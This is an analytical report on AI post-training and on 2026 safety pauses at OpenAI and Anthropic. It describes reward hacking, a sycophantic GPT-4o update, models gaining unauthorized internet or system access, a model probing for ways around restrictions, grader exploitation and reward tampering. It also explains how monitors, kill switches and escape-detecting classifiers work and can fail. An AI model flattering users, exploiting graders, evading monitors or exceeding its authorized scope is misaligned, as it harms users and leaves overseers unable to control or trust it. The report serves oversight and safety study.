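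Jose and Stastny also tried to get the same protection before RL by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, defended this view in debates and approved of its own exploits. But after the same RL, it became more misaligned than the models that had never seen the documents. On a combined scale where higher is worse, its runs scored 0.37 to 0.55, against 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents.

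That result is uncomfortable for anyone who wants to approve a model partway through training, because a reviewer who questioned this model after it had read the documents would have concluded that the protection was in place. Jose and Stastny also cite OpenAI work that found the effects of alignment training in mid-training often did not survive later post-training. But their own experiment used one model, one environment and a small amount of text, and they say that a larger or better-designed set of documents might do better.

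The evidence for the prompt itself is mixed. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute ran their own replication with other models and found no measurable benefit from it. But *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) found that asking for the unwanted behaviour while training on examples, without RL, reduced how much of it the model learned in all four settings tested. It also found that a prompt protects better if it brings out more of the behaviour before training. A team can use this to compare candidate prompts, but it has to run the comparison on the model it is about to train.

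So a sentence in the training instructions can change a model's character a lot in one setup and not at all in another. I don't expect many training plans to list such a sentence. Anthropic at least treats such sentences as important, since Jose and Stastny note that the constitution it uses to train Claude includes inoculation prompting.

### How long to train

Ettinger and colleagues released Olmo 3 Think after 750 steps of RL, then continued the same run to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. They stopped because of limited compute, and they say the scores were still rising.

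| Test | After worked examples | After preferences | After 750 RL steps | After 2,300 RL steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| IFBench, following instructions | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AlpacaEval, conversation | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

The safety score rose by almost 15 points during the extra steps, although safety was not one of the four areas of RL tasks. The model may have become better at following instructions in general, but that is a guess. The conversation score fell back to where it had been before the preference stage. A safety test at step 750 would have understated the model's safety at step 2,300, but in another run an early test could overstate it.

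In a run the team considered typical, each step took about 1,000 seconds. At that speed, the extra 1,550 steps would take about 18 days, twice as long as all the original post-training. Generating attempts took most of each step, and adjusting the weights took only about 125 seconds.

Competition can also limit how long a commercial developer spends on post-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI scaled up GPT-5's post-training as far as it could in the time available. Scaling it further would have required more experiments or training tasks than the company had, while rivals were ahead in programming. If that's right, the release date partly determined how much training the model got.

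### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Release doesn't end post-training either. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and had made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness by the following May, each involving new post-training. The company often tests many small changes separately and then combines them into one updated model, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

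The update OpenAI rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025 made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

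Adding a new signal can reduce the influence of the main one without anyone changing the main signal itself. As a hypothetical example, suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.8. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total and user approval for the rest, the honest answer wins by 0.80 to 0.72. If the main signal counts for 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.74 to 0.70. Training then pushes the model towards flattery, even though the honest answer still scores higher on the main signal.

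The update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which measure such things as mathematics, programming and chat quality. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release process included no test for it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI relied on the measurements over the testers' impressions.

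By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm without retraining. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since said it will treat problems with deception or personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is a proxy measurement or testers' judgement.

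This was an update to an existing product, so a review at the start of pretraining would have come far too early to catch the fault. A review of the update itself might also have missed it, because nobody was measuring the behaviour that went wrong. The only warning was the testers' unease. A rule such as "release if all tests pass" would have led to the same mistake. A useful rule would have to say what happens when experts object but have no measurements to support them.

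### A fault that outlived its cause

Post-training errors can also pass from one model to the next. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins unusually often. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after that launch. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. This personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. A feedback loop in training then spread the habit to other styles.

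OpenAI retired the "Nerdy" personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. But training of GPT-5.5 had started before the company found the cause, and the model mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the "Nerdy" personality.

The habit was harmless, and it was easy to spot by counting uses of the word "goblin". A reward signal that made a model slightly more deceptive would be far harder to notice. OpenAI's plan for GPT-5.5 may have been sensible when training started, but it still carried forward a fault from an earlier model's post-training.

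### Training on live use

In Cursor's post on real-time RL, dated 26 March 2026, Jackson and colleagues say the company can release a new version of Composer as often as every five hours.

Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version. The software turns users' reactions into scores, and the training system uses them to adjust the weights. Staff then test the new checkpoint for serious regressions and release it if the results are good. The cycle is short so that the model learns from feedback on its own recent behaviour. Cursor expects that training on data from earlier versions would make over-optimisation more likely.

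The reported gains are modest. The model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often than Composer 1.5's, and its users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in this kind of training but is also harder to get away with, because real users want their work done and will notice. If the score captures what users want, a higher score means a better model. GPT-4o's update is a good reason to doubt that the score does capture this. Users liked the sycophantic version in the trial, and their approval was part of the problem. Programming is probably safer than conversation, because faulty code eventually breaks, but it was Cursor's own monitoring that caught Composer's habit of avoiding risky edits.

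Outside reviewers could not examine each version at this pace. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra, and Composer would go through about 14 releases in that time. A reviewer could instead approve the rules of the cycle, including what counts as feedback, which tests every version must pass and what result stops a release. The tests would also need to be replaced regularly, because repeatedly selecting versions that do well on them would soon fit the versions to the tests.

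Cursor's experience shows that continual training on live use is technically possible at commercial scale. But Cursor is much smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic, and Composer is a specialised product, so this is not evidence that the leading laboratories update their main models this way.

### New models on old bases

A developer that starts from an existing base can make a new model without any pretraining. Cursor built Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, on the same checkpoint as Composer 2. That checkpoint comes from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor scaled up training, created harder RL environments and introduced new training methods. It reports that the new model is substantially better, especially on long tasks.

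Models built on the same Olmo 3 base can also score very differently. Olmo 3.1 Instruct, which replies directly, scored 89.5 on the safety tests, while the first reasoning version scored 68.8. On the AIME 2025 math test, the reasoning version scored 72.5 and Olmo 3.1 Instruct scored 57.9.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks. Until about September 2024, most language models used roughly 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New post-training methods that teach models to reason then let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model trained with these methods on $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training performs about as well as an older one with $200 million and $2 million,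 a total almost 90% lower. The exact figures for OpenAI's models are uncertain, and Epoch AI counts only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on all research compute, including experiments, probably rose.

Epoch AI says that GPT-5 was a smaller model with more post-training, which is different from reusing an old base. A review that looks only at the size of the pretraining run would miss either approach. If a review applied only to runs larger than the previous flagship's, GPT-5 would probably have been exempt.

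This balance between pretraining and post-training may not last. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers can scale up this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. If a developer spends $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training, one tenfold increase would make the two equal, and further growth would soon raise the total cost steeply. Epoch AI therefore expected OpenAI's next flagship to use more compute than GPT-4.5. Compute would then become a better signal again, if the count included post-training.

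Training compute can be hard to count. Epoch AI points out that a developer might use a large model to write training text for a smaller one, and that it's unclear whether the compute used to train the larger model belongs in the smaller one's total. The same question applies to Olmo 3, because models from other developers wrote many of its worked examples and all of the answers in its preference pairs. A rule that applies when a company starts pretraining would never have applied to Composer 2.5, because it was built on a model that Moonshot AI had already pretrained.

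## What happens to the plan when a safety problem appears during training?

Companies usually stop the part of the work they no longer trust, add safeguards and start again. The open projects' logs contain no stops of this kind, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several cases in which they paused, rolled back or postponed parts of training because of how their models had behaved or might behave.

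Such a stop can follow a rule written beforehand or a decision staff make on the spot. The table sorts the main cases this way, based mostly on the companies' own accounts, and both companies had good reason to present themselves as careful.

| What stopped | Made public | How long | Rule or judgement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: internal use of a long-running model | 20 July | Not given | Judgement |
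| OpenAI: RL on models intended for release | 18 August | Two weeks | Mostly judgement |
| OpenAI: its largest planned RL run | 18 August | Until 28 August | Partly a rule |
| Anthropic: one RL run, rolled back in February | 31 August | Three days of training lost | Judgement |
| Anthropic: changes to RL environments, in April | 31 August | About a month | Judgement |
| Anthropic: higher-risk RL environments | 31 August | Several weeks, longer for some | Judgement |
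| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | 25 September | 11 days | A rule for the first run, judgement for the rest |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Late September | Open-ended | Unclear |
| Anthropic: start of its next pretraining run | 30 November | At least six weeks | Judgement |

### A model that staff were already using

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI allowed limited internal use of a model trained to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. The company's existing tests had not caught this behaviour, so it paused access.

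Before restoring access, OpenAI turned the observed failures into new tests. It had found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long sessions, so it trained the model further on that skill, which kept it within its instructions for longer. OpenAI also built a monitor that reads a whole session and can pause it, because a series of steps that each look harmless can add up to something nobody would approve.

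OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards switched on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and staff judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. This is fairly weak evidence because there were few situations, the model does not always do the same thing when a situation is replayed, and the safeguards were developed from the same failures they were tested on. Still, OpenAI says it saw no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored limited access.

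The extra training could not have been in the original plan, because nobody knew about the problem until people used the model. OpenAI does not say who ordered the pause.

### Two weeks without RL

In July, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI models gained unauthorized access to systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI first stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. Staff then reviewed the affected jobs one at a time to decide which could resume.

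On 7 August the company also concluded that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both events as reasons for stopping RL for two weeks on the company's latest models intended for deployment. The company kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer while it ran smaller training runs and tests to gather evidence about the model's behaviour.

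OpenAI made three kinds of change. It isolated the machines that run code written by models, cut riskier jobs off from the internet, and applied its main alignment techniques at more stages of RL. The alignment work consisted of improving the models that grade answers so that they discourage unsafe behaviour, training models to be honest about what they have done, and covering more situations in which a model could harm outside systems. These alignment changes affect graders and tasks, the parts of a post-training plan that teams revise most often.

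The third change was that OpenAI made monitoring a condition for all RL training and evaluation with tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Previously, monitoring had covered only the runs that OpenAI considered riskiest. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token it produces. If something looks wrong, they alert automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the model's reasoning and actions. If a breach of a critical security boundary is likely, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

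The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it covers (inference is running a model, as opposed to adjusting its weights). Most of the work in RL is generating attempts, which is inference. If a plan fixed the total compute for attempts and monitoring, adding the monitoring would leave the team with about a sixth fewer attempts (1 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 0.83). A safety condition can therefore change how much a model trains, even if the tasks stay the same.

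The large run restarted on 28 August, after the new safety and security requirements were in place, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. The hold on the large run did not delay the version of Astra that OpenAI was about to release, because that run was for future versions. However, OpenAI says it also delayed parts of the upcoming version's development.

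OpenAI reports a test based on the July incident as evidence that Astra had improved. The test gave models very hard or impossible cybersecurity tasks and checked whether they tried to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. However, Astra's reasoning shows awareness of being tested more often than Sol's does, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real work.

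According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had always said it would act if "we felt" that models' abilities were outrunning safety. That condition depends on the company's judgement, so a reviewer has nothing to check.

### When the rule did not work

On 20 September an OpenAI research model in training gained limited internet access that its task did not allow. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and that a person began a review three minutes later. The run then continued for about two and a half hours because an automatic stop that staff expected did not happen.

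If the 30-minute rule covered this alert, as seems likely, OpenAI missed its own deadline by about two hours. The rule's wording may have contributed to the delay. In August OpenAI said it expected staff to pause the activity, but at the start of September Fortune (2026) described an automatic pause. If people inside the company also believed the pause was automatic, each of them had a reason to wait.

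OpenAI then went beyond the rule, which covered only the activity that set off an alert, and halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. RL training and internal inference resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident.

During the pause, OpenAI added blocks at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented the access. It also had teams of its own AI agents try to break out of the research environments, using code and hints from researchers. According to the company's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed these before training resumed. The company says it found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors, which doesn't rule out routes that take more effort.

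OpenAI has also replaced the stop mechanism that failed. IT之家, a Chinese technology site, reports that the new system, Control Room, can cut off a research job's further output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. OpenAI built it into the shared infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to write their own off switch.

Outsiders have checked only a little of this. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but both organisations said they had not verified the fixes.

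### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. Internal tests weighed against the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope, according to a September 2026 Reuters story about a Wall Street Journal report. About four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, partly because it was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope.

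OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) cites GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of holding a model back when the company needs more time to meet its safety standards. The company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. Its internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review such decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The document describes this general process but not who decided to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra or which standard it failed, so an outsider can't tell whether a rule blocked the release or senior staff lost confidence in the model.

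### Anthropic's stops before the summer

Anthropic made some of its changes months before its incidents became public. In February, while training Claude Mythos Preview with RL, staff noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The habit had spread from RL environments whose prompts did mention one. The model also added many caveats to its answers to earn a reward intended for honesty. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, and changed the environments.

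The Marin team did much the same when it threw away its first cooldown, but it was reacting to poor test scores, while Anthropic was reacting to the model's behavior. Anthropic's repair took few resources because staff caught the problem early. With Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in 2025, they had not discovered the model's tendency to exploit graders until late in training.

By spring, Anthropic was making RL environments faster than it could check them. It also discovered that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is really thinking. In April, the company froze all changes to its production RL environments for about a month. It wrote a specification for rewards and environments, rebuilt its review process, and required staff to recertify every repaired environment before it entered another run. During the freeze, staff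 flagged over 10% of the environments in the production mix for faults ranging from exploitable graders to broken tasks.

At one of the best-resourced laboratories, at least one in ten RL environments needed a repair. Some faults stayed in training longer than they should have because human reviewers mistook automated warnings for false alarms.

### Anthropic's higher-risk environments

On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported another incident from its own testing. Anthropic paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused its internal ones, and paused higher-risk RL environments for several weeks.

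For the evaluations, Anthropic built a classifier that detects attempts to get out of the test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier had to be changed for RL, because a model that is penalized every time a detector catches it may learn to avoid the detector while keeping the behaviour. Anthropic says it adapted the classifier so as not to reward evasion, but doesn't explain how. By 31 August most RL had resumed. Some high-risk environments were still waiting for human review, and others for a better classifier, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) also notes.

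Anthropic suspected that faulty RL environments had contributed to the incidents. To test this, it trained a large model on 80 real environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulated scenarios, the resulting model tampered with its own reward and attacked simulated systems to get a higher score. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not behave nearly as badly.

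The experiment supports pausing suspect environments, but it can't show how much they contributed to the real incidents. All 80 environments were chosen because they were exploitable, whereas a normal training mix contains mostly sound ones. Anthropic says cheating in training is not the only cause of such behaviour.

On 14 August, according to Axios, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. Some of its RL environments were probably on hold at the time. This is compatible with the statement, since pausing some environments is not the same as pausing a model, but a reader in mid-August could easily have concluded that Anthropic had paused nothing.

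### A delay before the run starts

Of these cases, only Anthropic's postponement of its next pretraining run, from November to January, affected pretraining directly, and it came before the run began. Dario Amodei said that no incident or specific concern had prompted it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced the delay, he argues that the size of the risk depends on developers' choices, including whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong.

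Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is using the delay to move more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, on top of the dozens of technical staff who moved earlier. It has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is also improving its RL environments and pretraining data.

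Before including significant algorithmic advances in training, Anthropic is assessing whether they are safe and whether staff can still monitor a model that uses them. It might therefore leave a better optimizer out of the run even if the optimizer passes the usual small-scale trials.

Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by January, according to WPXI. As reported, the condition sets a date for the decision but no measurable standard, which leaves it to the company's judgment.

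### What the rules covered

The clearest rule written in advance was in OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework and concerned safeguards during development at the Critical level. When Astra approached that level, OpenAI extended its monitoring beyond RL training and evaluations to every use of Astra with tools, and kept many Astra jobs on hold until they met stricter security standards. But the framework did not specify which safeguards would be sufficient, so staff worked that out while the jobs were waiting. Axios reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework at the same time, because most of it dated from 2023, when many of the risks were still theoretical.

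Most of the other stops were responses to problems that no rule had anticipated. OpenAI concluded from its experience with its long-running model that no fixed set of tests can predict every behaviour, and the evidence supports this. A reviewer who had approved only a list of dangerous test results would have had no grounds to stop that model, because its failures were not on the list.

Rules worked better as conditions for starting again. Anthropic's environments had to pass a new certification, and OpenAI's jobs had to move to isolated machines before they could resume. In April Anthropic had also reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and set strict criteria for each team to meet before returning to its normal work. Most teams met them by early summer. A reviewer could check conditions like these even if the stop was a surprise, provided the company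 wrote them down before anyone was impatient to resume.

An improvised stop can also lead to a rule for later ones. OpenAI decided on its summer pause case by case and adopted the 30-minute deadline as a result. Staff missed that deadline in September, which led to a faster way of stopping a run.

All the disclosed interruptions of work in progress seem to have affected RL, evaluations or internal use. This is because a model only predicts text during pretraining, so it has no chance to take an unauthorized action. It may still be acquiring the abilities that make such actions dangerous later. If companies react mainly to what a model does, they are unlikely to stop a pretraining run, however worrying its forecast loss.

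### Whether voluntary pauses last

Critics disagree about how significant these pauses were. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that neither company came close to the broad, lasting pause campaigners want. Its author still considers the pauses substantial and thinks Anthropic's halt to higher-risk RL environments was probably much more expensive than its break in evaluations. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, welcomed OpenAI's August pause and argued that a fixed delay matters less than taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards.

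Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, but told Axios that how long it lasted and how robust it was would depend on market pressures and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally. Competition was strong. Both companies were preparing to go public, and Amodei says that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

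Nothing binds the companies to pause again. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the company's revised safety policy by the research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic describes its public safety goals as ambitious but not as hard commitments. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company and sometimes doesn't, and that even its best practices are "woefully inadequate".

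In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto mentions a more cynical theory, that Amodei's first call for a slowdown, in September, was marketing ahead of Anthropic's share sale. He takes Amodei at his word, but doubts that an industry-wide slowdown will happen, because the American and Chinese governments both rejected the idea. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the pretraining delay, less than two weeks after they began trading. One day's price is weak evidence, since that day's news also included Amodei's proposals for regulation, but investors did not obviously treat the delay as the significant concession he said it was.

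The stronger reason for doubt is that OpenAI soon had to stop again. It restarted its largest RL run on 28 August, after concluding that the new requirements were in place. Twenty-three days later, a model in training got onto the internet, and the company halted far more of its work than it had in the summer.

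## What must be settled before a run under current laws and company policies?

Current laws and company policies require almost nothing to be settled before pretraining. The European, Californian and New York laws don't require a developer to get permission before it starts a training run. They mostly require documents, and most of those are due when the developer releases a model. The strictest rule on training itself is one OpenAI wrote for itself in September 2026, and it applies to reinforcement learning (RL), which comes after pretraining. Two months later Dario Amodei proposed that the law should require a risk assessment when training starts and let regulators block a run.

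### What the laws ask for

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to imposing a duty at the start of a run. As adopted in 2024, it presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, about ten times Olmo 3's pretraining. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that figure, or of learning that it will. A developer with a fixed compute budget learns this when it sets the budget, so the notice can come before training begins. The developer doesn't have to wait for an answer.

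Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the start of its large pretraining run and includes later training by the same developer, before or after release. Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute, which is about 10²⁴ operations for a base model trained with 3 × 10²⁴. This threshold matters for companies like Cursor, which built Composer on Moonshot AI's base model. The test is simple to apply, but it doesn't measure what the modification does, and a new reward signal can change a model's behaviour a lot while using little compute.

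The compute threshold in California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025, includes compute from fine-tuning and RL as well as pretraining. Large developers must publish a safety framework covering their general practices, and a transparency report when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. Neither document has to cover a particular run before that run begins. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortly before Anthropic's postponed pretraining run is due to start, is also mainly about safety plans and incident reports. These laws can be amended, so a developer planning a run would have to check the wording in force.

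A court could go further than these laws do. In September 2026, Florida's attorney general asked for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until it had guardrails approved by third parties. thezvi writes that he doesn't know whether the lawsuit has merit. Such an order would stop all development, including harmless runs.

### How OpenAI reads its legal duties

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's procedures intended to meet its duties under Californian and European law. It reflects OpenAI's own reading of the law, and a regulator might interpret some duties more strictly.

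The framework covers models that OpenAI has released, plus some that only its staff use, because of the risk that a model could get around human oversight. A model still in pretraining falls into neither group. OpenAI says its risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle, including during development", which lets the company choose the timing. Its firm commitment is to run a set of automated tests before deployment, with thresholds fixed in advance. A result at or above a threshold suggests that the model may have reached a new tier of danger. Staff then make a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, so the thresholds alone don't decide the outcome.

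If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model until it has added safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, the company may approve further development and internal use. This implies that development should stop when the risk is too high, but OpenAI states the consequence only for deployment.

Some protections must exist while a model is still in training. OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights, requires more than one person to approve access to them, and restricts outbound network connections from the environments where models run. A reviewer could inspect all these protections the day before a run.

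OpenAI is more specific about what reopens an assessment. When it accepts a risk, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they might stop holding. For models under the EU Act, it updates its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risk has been "materially undermined". Its examples are further post-training that materially changes the model's abilities, a riskier way of using or connecting the model, and a serious incident. It also decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update.

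The April 2025 GPT-4o update would probably not have met the first of these conditions, because its flattery was a change in behaviour and the example concerns abilities. Flattery also fits badly into the framework's four risk categories, which are cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Harmful manipulation is the closest, and OpenAI calls its approach to that category exploratory.

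OpenAI's reasons for not updating a model's report at the six-monthly check include a plan to release a more capable model in less than a month. If OpenAI then withholds the new model, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra, the old model stays in use and the reason for not updating its report no longer applies. The framework has no step for returning to the report at that point, though one of the other triggers might prompt an update.

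### Thresholds that a model can cross during training

The main company policies depend on what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for a model at the "Critical" level, "irrespective of deployment plans", but only once someone finds that the model has reached that level. If a developer tests rarely, its model could pass the threshold weeks before anyone knew, and the framework would not require the developer to stop in the meantime.

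The conditions can also change for reasons outside the run. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, as long as overall risk does not rise. The company can reopen an earlier assessment when new data appears, but management makes the final decision. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI, while rewriting the framework in August 2026, was adding safeguards earlier in development and applying tougher ones when it scaled up post-training.

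Anthropic presents its Responsible Scaling Policy as its own approach to risk, and it wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53. thezvi takes this as evidence that a company will submit one document to comply with the law and keep a different one "for real" when it needs to. The reason may be innocent, since a legal filing and an internal policy serve different purposes, and OpenAI also has two documents. Still, a reviewer who holds a company to its legal framework may not be reading the document that guides its staff.

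One threshold in Anthropic's policy, "dramatic acceleration" of AI research by AI itself, is not tied to any particular run. In November 2026 METR published an investigation of how much Anthropic's models were speeding up the company's own work. According to thezvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's main estimate was that abilities were advancing at about twice the earlier rate (with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not presenting an official finding, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Outsiders can't easily check the evidence because Anthropic redacted some of the key findings. If Cotra is right, Anthropic crossed the threshold through the combined effect of many models on many projects, so a review of one training plan would have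 been the wrong place to look for it.

Google DeepMind's arrangements are less clear from public accounts. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes automated safety tests, specialist teams who try to break the model's safeguards, and separate assessments of content safety and advanced capabilities in the documentation for Gemini models. These are tests of a model that already exists, and they don't show what DeepMind settles before a run or which later changes make it test again.

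### OpenAI's safety cases for RL

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026, during its 11-day halt to RL. It wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally this would be a full safety case of the kind used in aviation or nuclear power, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

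*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's report for a Chinese financial site, applies the condition to "starting or continuing" a run. OpenAI's sentence has only "continuing", which suited a company with paused runs waiting to resume. OpenAI probably intends the broader reading, since it would be odd to let a run start without documents it needs on its second day. Either way, a run that complies in its first week can stop complying in its third.

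The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only RL training, not internal or external deployment. They also leave out pretraining.

The documentation has to cover alignment, containment and monitoring. For alignment, AI agents and human reviewers check the training environments and fix those that a model could exploit, and staff adjust the graders to penalise exploits. The team tracks whether the model recognises that it is being tested, and sets the levels of this awareness at which work cannot proceed. Automated graders must not have access to the model's written reasoning.

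To test containment, OpenAI wants teams to attack their own sandboxes (the closed-off computing environments in which models work) and every service that a model could touch during training, such as a stored copy of parts of the internet. The attackers are checkpoints from frontier training runs, used only after a separate analysis of whether that is safe. Part of the evidence therefore comes from earlier training. A team can show before the run that an earlier model could not get out, but the new model may be better at escaping. OpenAI also wants everything the agents do to be recorded in storage that nobody can alter afterwards.

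The monitoring system has to catch nearly all misbehaviour of known types, which usually means accepting more false alarms. If staff don't acknowledge a priority alert by a deadline, the run pauses automatically. Eight days earlier, staff had wrongly counted on an automatic stop of this kind.

### Dissents and vetoes

Once the team has made its case, someone from another team writes a dissent, looking for weaknesses in the argument and independently estimating the risk. The training team must reply. For example, a team might argue that its sandbox has no route to the internet, and the dissenter might object that nobody has tested the DNS settings, which control how computers look up web addresses. According to ITHome, the escape on 20 September used a flaw in those settings. A dissenter might have missed the flaw, but would have been assigned to look for such gaps.

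Senior leaders then review the case. 卜 lists the research lead or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run alone. If each reviewer independently had a 70% chance of missing a serious flaw, all three would miss it and the run would go ahead 34% of the time (0.7³). With a majority vote, it would go ahead 78% of the time. The advantage of individual vetoes is smaller in practice, because the reviewers read the same case and work for the same company, so they are likely to miss the same things.

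The senior leader in charge of the run is accountable for the safety case and the response to any incident, and OpenAI ties that accountability to performance reviews. The company's internal oversight bodies can read the safety case, and auditors get enough access to check its claims.

Under OpenAI's rule for reopening a case, if a new problem such as a newly discovered security flaw could undermine the case, the company must start a plan for pausing all the affected runs. This applies whether or not the team changed the run. A different data mixture would not trigger the rule automatically, but a flaw in a shared sandbox could stop ten runs whose plans had not changed. Someone still has to notice that the new problem affects the case, which is easier if the case lists its assumptions.

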